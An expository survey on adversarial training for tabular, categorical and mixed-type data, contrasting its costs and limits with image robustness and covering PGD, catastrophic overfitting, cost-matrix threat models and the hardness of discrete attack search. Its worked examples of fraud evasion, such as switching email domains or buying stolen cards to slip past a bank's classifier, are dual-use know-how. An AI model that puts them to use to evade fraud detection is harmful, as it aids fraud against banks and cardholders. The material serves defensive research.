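# Adversarial training for categorical, mixed-type and other discrete data: costs, gains and limits compared with images

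## What adversarial training is and what it costs on images

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model harder to fool. During training, an algorithm alters each example to raise the model's current error, and the model then learns to give the right answer on the altered version. Researchers developed the method mainly on photographs. But many of the models that people have a motive to fool work on rows of a table, such as card payments, loan applications or medical records.

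An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong, while the right answer stays the same. For example, someone shifts the pixels of a horse photograph by amounts too small to notice, and the classifier labels it a dog. The same can happen to a bank's fraud classifier, which takes each payment as a row of fields (amount, country, device, the domain of the buyer's email address). A fraudster with a stolen card number cannot change every field, but a new email account costs almost nothing. If the bank would have blocked the payment but lets it through after the fraudster switches email domain, the edited row is an adversarial example, because the payment is still fraudulent.

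Most of what researchers know about defending against adversarial inputs comes from work on images. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that 70 to 80 percent of the literature concentrates on deep networks and mostly tests them on images. Images are therefore the natural baseline for judging both what adversarial training can achieve and its drawbacks.

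### The objective

Ordinary training looks for model weights that make the average loss small, the loss being a number that measures how wrong an answer is. Adversarial training puts an attacker inside the average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is its correct label, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over examples drawn from the distribution $D$. The model is $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ is all its adjustable weights. $L$ is the loss, usually cross-entropy, which grows as the model puts less probability on the correct label. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ chosen from $S$, the set of permitted changes. For images, $S$ usually contains every $\delta$ that changes no pixel by more than $\varepsilon$, the budget. The altered inputs $x+\delta$ make up the perturbation set.

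For each example, the inner part of the formula finds the permitted change that raises the loss most. The outer part chooses the weights that minimize the average of these worst losses. Keeping $y$ fixed assumes that no permitted change alters the right answer, which is not always true, even for images.

*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) traces this form to work by Madry and colleagues in 2017. For a deep network, the inner maximum has no simple formula, so practitioners approximate it with a search called the inner attack, which they repeat for every batch of training data.

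### Projected gradient descent on two pixels

The usual inner attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). With the weights frozen, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The sign of the gradient at each pixel shows whether brightening or darkening that pixel increases the loss. PGD uses only this sign and moves every pixel by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss. It then projects the result back into the allowed range, so a pixel that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value is returned to that limit. The attack repeats these steps from the new point.

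A made-up image of two pixels is enough to see it work. Both pixels start at 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, the budget is 0.10 and the step is 0.04. Let the model's score for the correct class be

$$z = 4x_1 - 1.7 + 20\,(x_1-0.47)(x_2-0.5),$$

where a positive score means a right answer, and let the loss be $\ln(1+e^{-z})$.

| Step | Direction (pixel 1, pixel 2) | Pixels after projection | Score | Loss |
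|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.300 | 0.554 |
| 1 | down, down | 0.46, 0.46 | 0.148 | 0.622 |
| 2 | down, up | 0.42, 0.50 | −0.020 | 0.703 |
| 3 | down, up | 0.40, 0.54 | −0.156 | 0.774 |
| 4 | down, up | 0.40, 0.58 | −0.212 | 0.805 |
| 5 | down, up | 0.40, 0.60 | −0.240 | 0.820 |

At the start, darkening either pixel increases the model's loss. After one step, the slope for the second pixel has changed sign, so the attack begins to brighten that pixel. Step 3 would take the first pixel to 0.38, below the permitted minimum, so the projection returns it to 0.40. The attack ends in a corner of the permitted square, which for this function happens to be the point with the highest loss.

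A one-step attack that uses the whole budget along the first direction reaches (0.40, 0.40), where the score is +0.04 and the model is still right. So this model withstands a one-step attack but fails a five-step attack with the same budget. The difference is important below because people use one-step attacks when they want to save money.

Real attacks on images differ mostly in size. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images in ten classes, the standard budget is 8/255, which means that no pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by more than 8. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses ten steps of 2/255 each, starting from a random point within this budget.

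### What the inner attack costs

An ordinary training update takes one forward pass, which computes the model's output, and one backward pass, which computes the gradients for the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so the whole update takes about three units, where one unit is a forward pass. A $k$-step inner attack adds $k$ forward and $k$ backward passes before the update. These backward passes take only about one unit each because they need gradients only for the image. The total is roughly $2k+3$ units, or 23 for ten steps, which is nearly eight times the computation of an ordinary update. Bartoldson and colleagues get 27 units, or nine times the computation, because they train with TRADES, a loss that balances performance on clean and attacked inputs and needs the model's output on both.

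Two well-known methods reduce the computation that adversarial training needs. One is free adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues proposed in 2019 and which gets the gradients for both the pixels and the weights from a single backward pass. In Awad and colleagues' description of the algorithm, the trainer runs a batch forward and backward once, uses the pixel gradient to move the perturbation one step, and uses the weight gradient to update the model. The trainer then repeats this on the same batch, keeping the perturbation, for $K$ rounds in total. Trainers usually make correspondingly fewer passes over the data. The attack needs no backward passes of its own, but the model changes between its steps.

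Single-step training replaces PGD with a cruder attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes the one big step described in the two-pixel example. A common variant first moves to a random point inside the permitted set and steps from there.

Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, measured what these shortcuts save. They used more than twenty methods to train the same network, a ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 for 100 passes over the data, with no extra images. In the table, clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test images, and robust accuracy is accuracy on the same images after AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks, at the 8/255 budget.

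| Inner attack | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Training time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.35 | 44.33 | 6,954 |
| PGD, with averaged weights | 82.36 | 50.49 | 7,027 |
| Free | 75.20 | 44.34 | 1,979 |
| Single step | 69.17 | 37.28 | 1,996 |
| Single step, random start | 77.66 | 43.09 | 1,902 |
| LIET, a refined single-step method | 80.68 | 49.99 | 2,605 |

Free training matches plain PGD's robust accuracy in under a third of the time, but its clean accuracy is ten points lower. LIET comes within half a point of the best PGD run in 37 percent of the time. On images, then, the inner attack now takes little time, provided the training run does not go wrong.

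### Catastrophic overfitting

Partway through single-step adversarial training, accuracy against multi-step attacks can fall to almost zero, while accuracy against the single-step attack used in training stays high or even rises. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. It differs from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy declines gradually, as *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) notes.

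*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) is the closest study of catastrophic overfitting so far. In a plain single-step run on CIFAR-10, accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 45% to 0.5% within one pass over the data. Pan then repeated the training, saving the model every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under the ten-step attack dropped from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Over those 100 batches, the directions of the training attack and PGD went from closely aligned (a cosine of 0.82) to unrelated (0.00). The training attack no longer worked, so the model was in effect training on clean data.

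Training doesn't correct this because the training loss is nearly flat between the robust and the collapsed weights, so gradient descent has almost no gradient to follow in that direction. Pan measured the training loss and robustness along a straight line in weight space from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. The loss stayed within 7.5 percent of its level, while robustness fell by 69 to 77 percent.

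*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) explains the collapse in terms of the training data. Some single-step attacks produce "abnormal" examples, which lower the loss instead of raising it. Training on these examples distorts the decision boundary further, which produces more of them. The two accounts seem compatible, since a useless attack direction and a growing number of harmless attacked examples are much the same failure measured in different places.

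*SORA* (2026) lists several kinds of remedy, including random starts, regularisation and step sizes that adapt during training. None fully solves the problem, and results still depend partly on chance. One regularised method in Pan and Yao's benchmark, ELLE, averaged 32% robust accuracy over three runs with a standard deviation of 25 points. Pan's fix is to monitor robustness on held-out images and, when it falls more than 8 points below its best, reset the weights to their running average. Without this safeguard, Pan's base method collapsed in half its runs. With it, all four runs survived and reached 50.45% robust accuracy, level with the best PGD figure in the table at about half the training time. By Pan's calculation, however, four successful runs are consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The safeguard also doesn't work for plain single-step training, because the running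 average of the weights drifts too.

In Pan's measurements, accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86% after the collapse. Anyone who checked the model with that attack would have concluded that it was more robust than ever. A model trained with a low-compute inner attack therefore needs to be tested with a much stronger one, and on data where strong attacks are slow, that test also takes a lot of compute.

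### Where image robustness stands

The 50% figures above come from a small network with no extra data, and the best results are higher. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, the public leaderboard for robust models. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at the 8/255 budget has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. It dates from 2024, as do the newest models on the leaderboard. Accepting less robustness can preserve more clean accuracy. RobustBench lists MixedNUTS, which combines a robust and an ordinary classifier, at 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy.

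Progress to this point has been slow. The best robust accuracy was 70.69% and then 71.07% in 2023, and in 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71%, with 93.68% clean accuracy. The current record adds the MeanSparse post-processing step to an adversarially trained network with the same architecture as theirs, so most of its training computation is presumably theirs as well. Their training used over $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations and 500 million training samples, nearly all of them synthetic images from generative models. By their estimation method, this is a few percent of the computation it took to train the seven-billion-parameter Llama language model, although the classifier only sorts small images into ten classes.

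Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws to more than two hundred training runs and predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, so more compute will not close the gap. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, a billion times as many as they used.

Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy, though papers on robust models seldom state by how much. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier scores 99.5%, which is 5.9 points above the clean accuracy of the record-holding robust model. Averaged over all 98 CIFAR-10 models at this budget, Bunzel puts the loss at 12 points against the best ordinary model and 7.6 against an ordinary model of the same architecture. The second figure is the fairer measure of the loss from adversarial training itself, although Bunzel had to substitute a related architecture for more than half of the models. The loss is larger on harder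 tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the most robust model has 75.13% clean and 44.78% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary model has 96.08% clean accuracy.

Awad and colleagues found that adversarially trained models can be used to craft stronger attacks on other models. They adversarially trained 36 image architectures and used some of them to craft attacks on others, at twice the standard budget. Attacks crafted on ordinary models left ordinary targets with 33% accuracy, while those crafted on adversarially trained models left ordinary targets with 27% and adversarially trained targets with only 13%. An adversarially trained model that is leaked or published is therefore more useful to attackers than an ordinary one.

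### Rows, categories and trees

Unlike pixels, the values in a table row can be of different kinds. Some features are numerical, like the amount of a payment. Some are ordinal, meaning they have an order but no fixed spacing, like a credit grade. Others are categorical, with one value out of a finite list, like a country or an email domain. Records that combine these kinds are called mixed-type data. Some changes to a categorical feature can be much harder than others. Kireev and colleagues point out that anyone can move to a gmail.com address, but rr.com no longer accepts new users, so a fraudster without an old account cannot switch to it.

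A neural network takes numbers as input, and the simplest way to turn categories into numbers is one-hot encoding. A feature with four possible values becomes a vector of four entries, with a 1 in the position of the actual value and 0s elsewhere. For example, the second of four email domains becomes (0, 1, 0, 0). This keeps the categories equally far apart and avoids implying a false order, but the vectors are very long when a feature has many possible values.

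An embedding replaces each category's one-hot vector with a shorter list of real numbers, which the network learns along with its other weights. These lists are the columns of a matrix $Q$, and multiplying $Q$ by a one-hot vector selects the matching column. If the second column is (0.7, −0.2), the network receives those two numbers whenever the second domain appears. Gradients can be computed through this multiplication. But with four domains, only four points in the plane represent a domain, and a PGD step from one of them will almost certainly land on a point that represents none.

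Many practitioners use tree ensembles instead of neural networks for tabular data, and on some datasets the ensembles perform better. A decision tree sorts a row through a series of yes-or-no questions (is the amount above 200? is the account less than a month old?) until it reaches a leaf, which holds a prediction. A random forest averages many such trees, while gradient boosting adds them one at a time, each trained to reduce the errors of those before it. The output of these models stays constant until a value crosses a threshold, then jumps. The gradient is therefore zero between thresholds and undefined at the jumps, so it gives PGD no direction to move in. Robust training methods for trees exist, but they don't rely on this gradient.

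By comparison, images are convenient in three ways: they have usable gradients, a simple distance ball and no invalid inputs. Gradients are usable because a pixel can move from 0.50 to 0.46 and the network responds smoothly. The distance ball, meaning every image within $\varepsilon$ of the original, gives all pixels the same limit, so projection only requires clipping each pixel. There is no sensible unit for setting one limit on changes to both an email domain and a home address. Any grid of pixel values is also an image of some sort, whereas the vector (0.04, 0.96, 0, 0) doesn't represent any email domain. An attack can avoid invalid inputs by searching among valid values without gradients, but the graph search that Kireev and colleagues used took 1 to 10 seconds per example.

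Even on images, limiting the size of the perturbation does not always keep the label true. Bartoldson and colleagues showed three members of their team and the language model GPT-4 the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Based on the answers, they classed 727 as invalid because the labelled object was no longer recognisable or the picture now plainly showed something else, even though every pixel was within 8 levels of its original value. They estimate that people would score only about 90% on the full attacked test set.

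## Specifying what an attacker can change in a record

On CIFAR-10, one number, 8/255, defines the whole perturbation set. Tables have no such standard number, so before training starts, someone has to decide whether and how an attacker can change each field. If the set leaves out a change that attackers can make, the inner attack never tries it, and the model isn't trained to resist it. If the set includes changes that nobody can make, training makes the model rely less on reliable features, which lowers clean accuracy without improving robustness to real attacks.

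### Fields the attacker controls

A feature is mutable if the attacker can change it. *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal* (Mathov, Levy and colleagues, 2020) gives blood type and a customer's past transactions as examples of immutable features. An attacker could edit these values in a file but could not change the facts they record. Often an attacker controls only some of the features in a record. A loan applicant, for example, states an income and a purpose for the loan but cannot edit the credit bureau's entries. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), a benchmark of neural networks for tables, treats 19 features of its loan dataset as immutable because the lender controls them. In its network-traffic dataset, 432 of the 756 features are mutable.

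An attack can respect this list by multiplying every step by a mask, a vector of ones and zeros that freezes the immutable features. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, measured the mask's effect by attacking undefended neural networks and counting the altered records that were still valid and had changed the model's prediction. On IEEE-CIS, a public dataset of about 590,000 online payments, the mask cut the average count from 93.7 to 4.3, but on loans from the company Lending Club, it raised the count from 2,071 to 2,832.

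The success rate rose on the loan data, even though a mask only removes options, because every record that flipped a prediction was now valid. The success rates that Zeng and colleagues report imply that about 2,830 predictions flipped with or without the mask, but without it about a quarter of those records broke a rule and did not count. The mask barely hindered the attacker because the model relied on fields that borrowers control. On IEEE-CIS, the model relied mostly on fields that fraudsters can't change.

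Once the mutable features are listed, the simplest defence is to stop using them. An adversarially trained model is only worth using if it is more accurate than a model without those features. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, replaced every mutable feature with zero, which makes the assumed attacks impossible. For detecting Twitter bots, accuracy went from 77.5% to 77.3%, so adversarial training was unnecessary. On IEEE-CIS it fell from 75.5% to 68.5%, and on home loans from 68.0% to 55.6%, not far above guessing.

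### Rules, and the class the attacker wants

An altered record must also be a plausible record. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, separates rules about single features from rules that link several. An age must be a whole number in a plausible range, and a category must come from the list of allowed values. A rule that links features, such as total debt equalling mortgage debt plus card debt, is a relational constraint. An attack can enforce relational constraints by repairing the record after each step.

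An attack can be made realistic by rules about which changes are valid and by a cost for each change, but researchers have mostly developed these two approaches separately. Simonetto and colleagues specify 360 constraints for the network-traffic data but assign no costs to changes, while Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso assign a cost to every change but avoid features that depend on one another.

The attacker's goal narrows the set further. Fraudsters want a fraudulent payment to pass as honest, and hardly anyone wants the reverse. Kireev and colleagues, in the 2023 paper on categorical data, therefore consider only attacks that aim for the "non-fraud" class. Simonetto and colleagues likewise attack only examples from the critical class in each dataset, such as phishing addresses or malware. Training against errors in both directions would lower accuracy to defend against attacks that few attackers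 have a reason to make.

### The price of each change

Kireev and colleagues describe the possible changes to a categorical feature with a cost matrix. If feature $i$ has $t_i$ possible values, its matrix $C_i$ has $t_i$ rows and $t_i$ columns, and the entry $C_i^{jk}$ is the price of changing value $j$ to value $k$. Keeping the same value costs nothing, so the diagonal is zero. An impossible change costs infinity. The price of altering a whole record $x$ into $x'$ is the sum over its $m$ features:

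$$c(x,x')=\sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i(x_i,x'_i), \qquad c_i(x_i^j,x_i^k)=C_i^{jk}.$$

The perturbation set is every valid $x'$ with $c(x,x')\le\varepsilon$, where the budget $\varepsilon$ is now a sum of money.

The matrix need not be symmetric. In a dataset of bank account applications, one feature records whether the applicant's email address comes from a free or a paid provider. With "free" as the first value and "paid" as the second, the prices give

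$$C=\begin{pmatrix}0 & \$10\\ \$0.10 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Another feature in that dataset counts the email addresses seen on a device over eight weeks. An attacker can raise it for $0.10 but cannot lower it, because that would mean deleting the bank's records. Kireev and colleagues handle numerical features in the same way by sorting their values into ten bins and treating each bin as a category.

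For IEEE-CIS, they price changes to three features. Changing the device type costs $0.10, since the attacker controls the device or can imitate another. A yahoo.com email address costs $0.12 from an online shop, while an earthlink.net address requires an internet subscription, which they put at $50. A stolen Visa or Mastercard costs $20 on darknet markets, and a stolen Discovery or American Express card costs $25.

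Suppose a fraudster starts with a gmail.com address and a Visa card. With these prices, the three budgets below allow the following.

| Budget | Affordable changes | Most expensive combination |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | Device type, yahoo.com address | Both, for $0.22 |
| $10 | The same two | The same, for $0.22 |
| $100 | All of the above, earthlink.net address, any of the stolen cards | New device type, earthlink.net and a Discovery or American Express card, for $75.10 |

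Raising the budget from $1 to $10 does not help the attacker here. Kireev and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained and attacked networks at a range of budgets. Accuracy dropped steeply at budgets below $1, levelled off, and dropped again once the attacker could afford the expensive email domains. Protecting against a $10 attacker may therefore reduce accuracy only slightly more than protecting against a $1 attacker.

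### Counting changes, measuring distance or adding up money

Money is one of three common budgets. The simplest alternative is to count the changed features and allow at most $k$ of them (researchers call this the $L_0$ distance). A weighted distance instead gives each feature a weight $w_i$ and requires

$$\sum_i w_i\,|x'_i-x_i|\le\varepsilon,$$

where switching to any other category counts as a difference of 1. The 2022 paper by Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso in effect did this for the same three IEEE-CIS features, with flat prices of $0.10 for the device, $0.20 for any email domain and $20 for any card. The budgets rank the same attacks quite differently:

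| Attack | Features changed | Weighted distance (flat prices) | Money (cost matrix) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New device type and yahoo.com | 2 | 0.30 | $0.22 |
| earthlink.net | 1 | 0.20 | $50 |
| Stolen American Express card | 1 | 20 | $25 |

Counting changed features ranks the cheapest attack as the largest. Setting one price per feature ranks the card correctly, but it makes an earthlink.net address as easy to get as a yahoo.com one, because every change of email domain has the same price.

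Mathov and colleagues support counting changed fields, arguing that real attackers want to change as few as possible and that distances such as $L_2$ are misleading when one feature is a salary and another a number of children. Counting also requires no research into what each change costs an attacker. It seems reasonable where changes take similar effort, but a bank that counts a new email account and a new stolen card equally ignores what it knows about how much harder the card is to get.

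When nobody can put a price on changing a feature, a ranking of costs may be enough. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) sorts the cost of raising and of lowering each feature into four levels, from negligible to high, and assigns each level a permitted range. The costs include more than purchase prices. For example, removing cryptocurrency-mining code from a malicious website would help the site evade detection but would also end the income from mining.

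Separate limits on each feature cannot cap the attacker's total spending, however. If each feature had its own $50 limit, the fraudster could buy both an earthlink.net address and an American Express card, although together they cost $75. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso make this objection to the per-feature limits common in work on decision trees. A budget in money is also in the same unit as the attacker's gains, so utility-based training can set each record's budget according to what the fraud would earn.

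A money budget is still a weighted distance, but its weights depend on the starting record. For example, a payment with the second of four email domains is encoded as (0, 1, 0, 0), and its weights are the second row of the cost matrix, $(C^{21}, 0, C^{23}, C^{24})$. Moving to the third domain changes the second and third entries by 1 each, so the weighted sum is $0+C^{23}$, which is the price of that move. Cat-PGD, a version of PGD for categorical features, relies on this weighted distance to keep its steps within the budget.

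### Why an equal radius fits tables badly

The equal limit used for pixels does not suit one-hot categories, because switching a category changes two entries by 1 each. Any per-entry limit below 1 rules out every change of category, while a limit of 1 lets the attacker change all the categories at once. No single limit can therefore allow a new email domain but forbid replacing the stolen card. Zeng and colleagues use a limit of 0.1, so by this arithmetic the valid attacks they counted changed only numerical features. They describe the limit as a stress test rather than a model of what attacks cost, and call for monetary budgets in future work.

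For images, the norm ball is a proxy for changes a person should not notice. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso question whether imperceptibility means anything for a payment. It is unclear whether a change from $200 to $201, or from an Android phone to an iPhone, counts as perceptible. Perceptibility may not matter either, since a fraudster gains more by getting $2,000 past the detector than $200, even though the change is easy to see.

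As with images, a small change to a record can change the right answer. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant whose status changes from employed to unemployed. Only one feature changes, but the applicant is now a greater risk and the lender may be right to refuse. Adversarial training that kept the old label on this record would teach the model a mistake. This is less of a problem in fraud detection, because a payment made with a stolen card is fraudulent whatever the device or email address.

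Simonetto and colleagues nevertheless keep the $L_2$ distance in TabularBench. They point out that researchers have proposed several measures of imperceptibility for tables but have not compared them with one another or tested them against human judgment, so there is no clear reason to prefer any of them. Using a familiar distance lets others compare more than 200 models on the same terms, and the software accepts other distances. This is a fair argument against untested measures of imperceptibility, but it has less force against prices, which are not meant to measure what people notice and which a defender can check against a market. Prices are not always available, however. One of TabularBench's tasks is to predict whether patients will survive intensive care, and it is hard to say who would pay to alter such a record, or how much.

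### When the prices are wrong

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) name the need to estimate costs and budgets correctly as the main limitation of their work. They warn that their prices may fluctuate, and they leave open what happens to a model trained on the wrong ones. In their experiments, an attacker with a budget of $1,000 still made a high profit against a model trained for a budget of $10.

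If every assumed price is at or below the true one, the assumed perturbation set contains every change the attacker can afford. A defender therefore needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, as Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso note. The flat $0.20 price for email domains is slightly too high for yahoo.com, at $0.12, but it is below the true price of the expensive domains. With a $10 budget, training at the flat price covers switches to earthlink.net, whereas the $50 price rules them out and lets the model treat such an address as a sign of honesty. That helps accuracy but would leave the model vulnerable if someone started selling earthlink.net accounts for $5.

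*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* compared 19 robust models for detecting spam links on Twitter, trained with different permitted ranges of change. Wider ranges generally lowered accuracy and raised false alarms, and they did not always make the model more robust.

Theory on how much harm a small error in this specification can do comes from strategic classification, the study of people who change their features to get a better decision. In *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023) prove a result for linear classifiers and any two cost functions that weight the features differently, however slightly. There is a distribution of data on which a classifier can be perfect under either cost, but every classifier that is perfect under one does no better than chance under the other. This is a worst case, with data chosen to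 exploit the error, and the proof uses smooth distances as costs rather than a list of costs for individual changes. In *Learning Losses for Strategic Classification*, however, Lechner and Urner (2022) represent what people can do as a graph that links each record to those it can become, and show that small changes to this graph have limited effects on learning.

The two results are easy to reconcile for a price list, because a price matters only when it determines whether the attacker can afford something. With a budget of $10, the attacker can't afford an earthlink.net address at either $50 or $30. The price of a yahoo.com address could rise from $0.12 to $9.90, and the attacker could still buy it along with a new device type. But if the price of stolen Visa cards fell from $20 to $9.99, a change the model was never trained against would become possible on nearly every payment. It is therefore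 safest to set the budget within a wide gap between prices.

A defender who is unsure of the costs can also train against a whole set of them. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) proposes choosing the classifier $f$ that does best under the worst cost in a plausible set $\mathcal{C}$:

$$\min_{f}\;\max_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\;\sum_i L\big(\Delta_f^{c}(x_i),\,y_i,\,f\big),$$

where $\Delta_f^{c}(x_i)$ is the record that person $i$ would submit when facing classifier $f$ and cost $c$. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld supply algorithms that provably approach the best solution for linear classifiers. Their guarantee survives drifting costs, provided the true cost stays inside the set. With an attacker who simply maximises the loss and a price range for each change, the worst case is always the bottom of every range, since lower prices only add options. The defender can then use ordinary adversarial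 training with the lowest plausible prices, and needs to retrain only if a real price falls below its range.

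## Why searching for the worst discrete change is expensive

Once a defender has specified the perturbation set, the inner attack must find the most harmful record in it. For an image, ten PGD steps give an approximate answer. For categorical data, the obvious method is to try every possible change, but there are usually far too many.

He, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack & Adversarial Training*, attacked a classifier that rates reports from an intrusion prevention system, which watches a network for attacks. Each report has 20 features, and each feature takes one of 1,103 values. An attacker who may change one feature has 20 × 1,102 = 22,040 options. A second change adds

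$$\binom{20}{2}\times 1102^2 = 190 \times 1{,}214{,}404 \approx 231\text{ million}$$

more. With exactly five changes there are about $2.5\times10^{19}$ options. At 1.6 milliseconds per model call, which is roughly the speed in this experiment, trying every pair of changes would take more than four days for a single record.

### What the hardness results prove

Bao, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs*, describe the attack as a knapsack problem, the task of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits within a bag's weight limit. Each possible change is an item. Its weight is how much it counts toward the attack's limit, and its value is how much it increases the loss. The problem is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in its size.

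Bao and colleagues limit the number of changed features, so every change uses the same amount of the budget. If the effects of the changes added up, as they do in a linear model, the attacker could find the most harmful replacement for each feature and keep the top five. With this kind of budget, the problem is hard because the effects interact. For example, changing the device may affect the prediction only if the email address changes too.

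In decision trees, such interactions can encode a hard problem. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) proves this using 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem. The task in 3-SAT is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "A or B or not C". The proof turns each clause into a small tree that checks whether the relevant inputs are above 0.5. Suppose there are $m$ clauses, and each tree returns 1 if its clause is true and $-m$ if it is false. The total is then positive only if every clause is true, so anyone who can find an input with a positive score can solve the 3-SAT problem. The inputs in this proof are real numbers, and there is no budget.

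These are worst-case results, and models trained in practice may be much easier to attack, as the 2015 paper notes for trees. For example, He and colleagues changed the intrusion classifier's prediction on 66% of records by altering a single feature. Bao and colleagues found that changing one feature in their classifier for the same data shifted the model's confidence by more than 0.5 on average, while no other feature shifted it by as much as 0.2. A search that finds this feature early needs little further work.

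Hardness matters more for a defender who wants proof that no permitted change will fool the model. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness Against Evasion Attack on Categorical Data*, Bao, Han and colleagues say this certification problem is also NP-hard, but argue that greedy search can handle it if the classifier is smooth enough.

### When greedy search has a guarantee

Greedy search makes the most harmful single change, then the most harmful change given the first, and so on until it exhausts the budget. There is a guaranteed limit on how far its score can fall below the best possible if extra changes never reduce the attack's score and have diminishing returns. Diminishing returns, or submodularity, means that a change adds at least as much to a small set of changes as to a larger set that contains it.

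Suppose the best $K$ changes together would raise the score by $G$. If changes have diminishing returns, at least one of these $K$ changes closes at least $1/K$ of the gap between the current score and the score they would reach together. Greedy search picks the change that raises the score most, so each round leaves at most $1-1/K$ of the gap. After $K$ rounds, at most $(1-1/K)^K$ of the original gap remains, which is always below $1/e$, or about 37%. Greedy search therefore achieves at least 63% of $G$.

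Neural networks rarely have exactly diminishing returns. Some earlier work forced them to by restricting the network's weights, which can make the model less accurate. *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data* instead measures how far a model is from this property. Let $g(S)$ be the highest score the attacker can reach using any of the changes in $S$. The submodularity ratio is

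$$\gamma=\min_{S,A}\frac{\sum_{a\in A}\big[g(S\cup\{a\})-g(S)\big]}{g(S\cup A)-g(S)},$$

which compares the gains from adding the changes in $A$ separately with the gain from adding them together. Greedy search then achieves at least $1-e^{-\gamma}$ of the best possible gain. This is 63% for $\gamma=1$, 39% for $\gamma=0.5$ and less than 10% for $\gamma=0.1$.

Smoothness matters because it gives $\gamma$ a lower bound. The proof requires that the error of a linear approximation to the classifier's score grow no faster than the square of the distance moved. The smoother the model, the higher the bound. For a very irregular network, the bound may be so low that the guarantee is weak. Even 63% of the best possible gain may not be enough to change the prediction when the best attack would change it, and adversarial training on such a record would miss the successful attack.

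*Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (2021) gives an example of an attack on BERT, a language model, where diminishing returns fail. One more change added 0.0024 to the score after a small set of changes, but 0.0281 after a larger set that included the smaller one. The larger set also had a lower score than the smaller one. A single example doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that the 63% guarantee can't be assumed for such models.

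The guarantee also makes the search slower. Since an extra change can lower the score, computing $g(S)$ means testing the new change with every subset of the earlier ones, and each round doubles the number of subsets. By Bao and colleagues' formula, searching for five changes to an intrusion record takes up to about 576,000 model calls, which is far fewer than $2.5\times10^{19}$ but still far more work than ten gradient steps.

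### Exhaustive, greedy and gradient-guided search

He and colleagues compared four simpler searches, each with two stages. The first stage chooses which features to change, either by trying every replacement for every feature or by computing one gradient and taking the features where it is largest. The second stage chooses the new values, either by trying every combination or by choosing one feature's value at a time. With $n$ features, $d$ values per feature and at most $\varepsilon$ changes, the number of model calls per record is as follows.

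| Search | Model calls | Intrusion data, 2 changes | Intrusion data, 5 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | $nd+d^{\varepsilon}$ | 1,238,669 | $1.6\times10^{15}$ |
| Greedy | $nd+\varepsilon d$ | 24,266 | 27,575 |
| Gradient-guided exhaustive | $d^{\varepsilon}$, plus one gradient | 1,216,609 | $1.6\times10^{15}$ |
| Gradient-guided greedy | $\varepsilon d$, plus one gradient | 2,206 | 5,515 |

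Even the exhaustive search can miss the worst candidate, because it tries combinations only for the features it has already chosen. With two changes, it tests about 1.2 million of the 231 million candidates.

He and colleagues compared these searches with their own relaxed attack, which follows gradients through the category probabilities. Besides the intrusion data, they used news articles with 70 possible substitutes at each position, and gene fragments with 60 positions and five possible values at each. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded and the average running time. A dash means the search took more than ten hours.

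| Data and attack | 2 changes | 4 changes | 5 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Intrusion** | | | |
| Exhaustive | 81.2%, 2,028 s | – | – |
| Greedy | 71.3%, 38.1 s | 85.3%, 41.5 s | 91.1%, 43.2 s |
| Gradient-guided exhaustive | 75.4%, 1,022 s | – | – |
| Gradient-guided greedy | 63.7%, 2.01 s | 75.9%, 3.74 s | 82.4%, 4.56 s |
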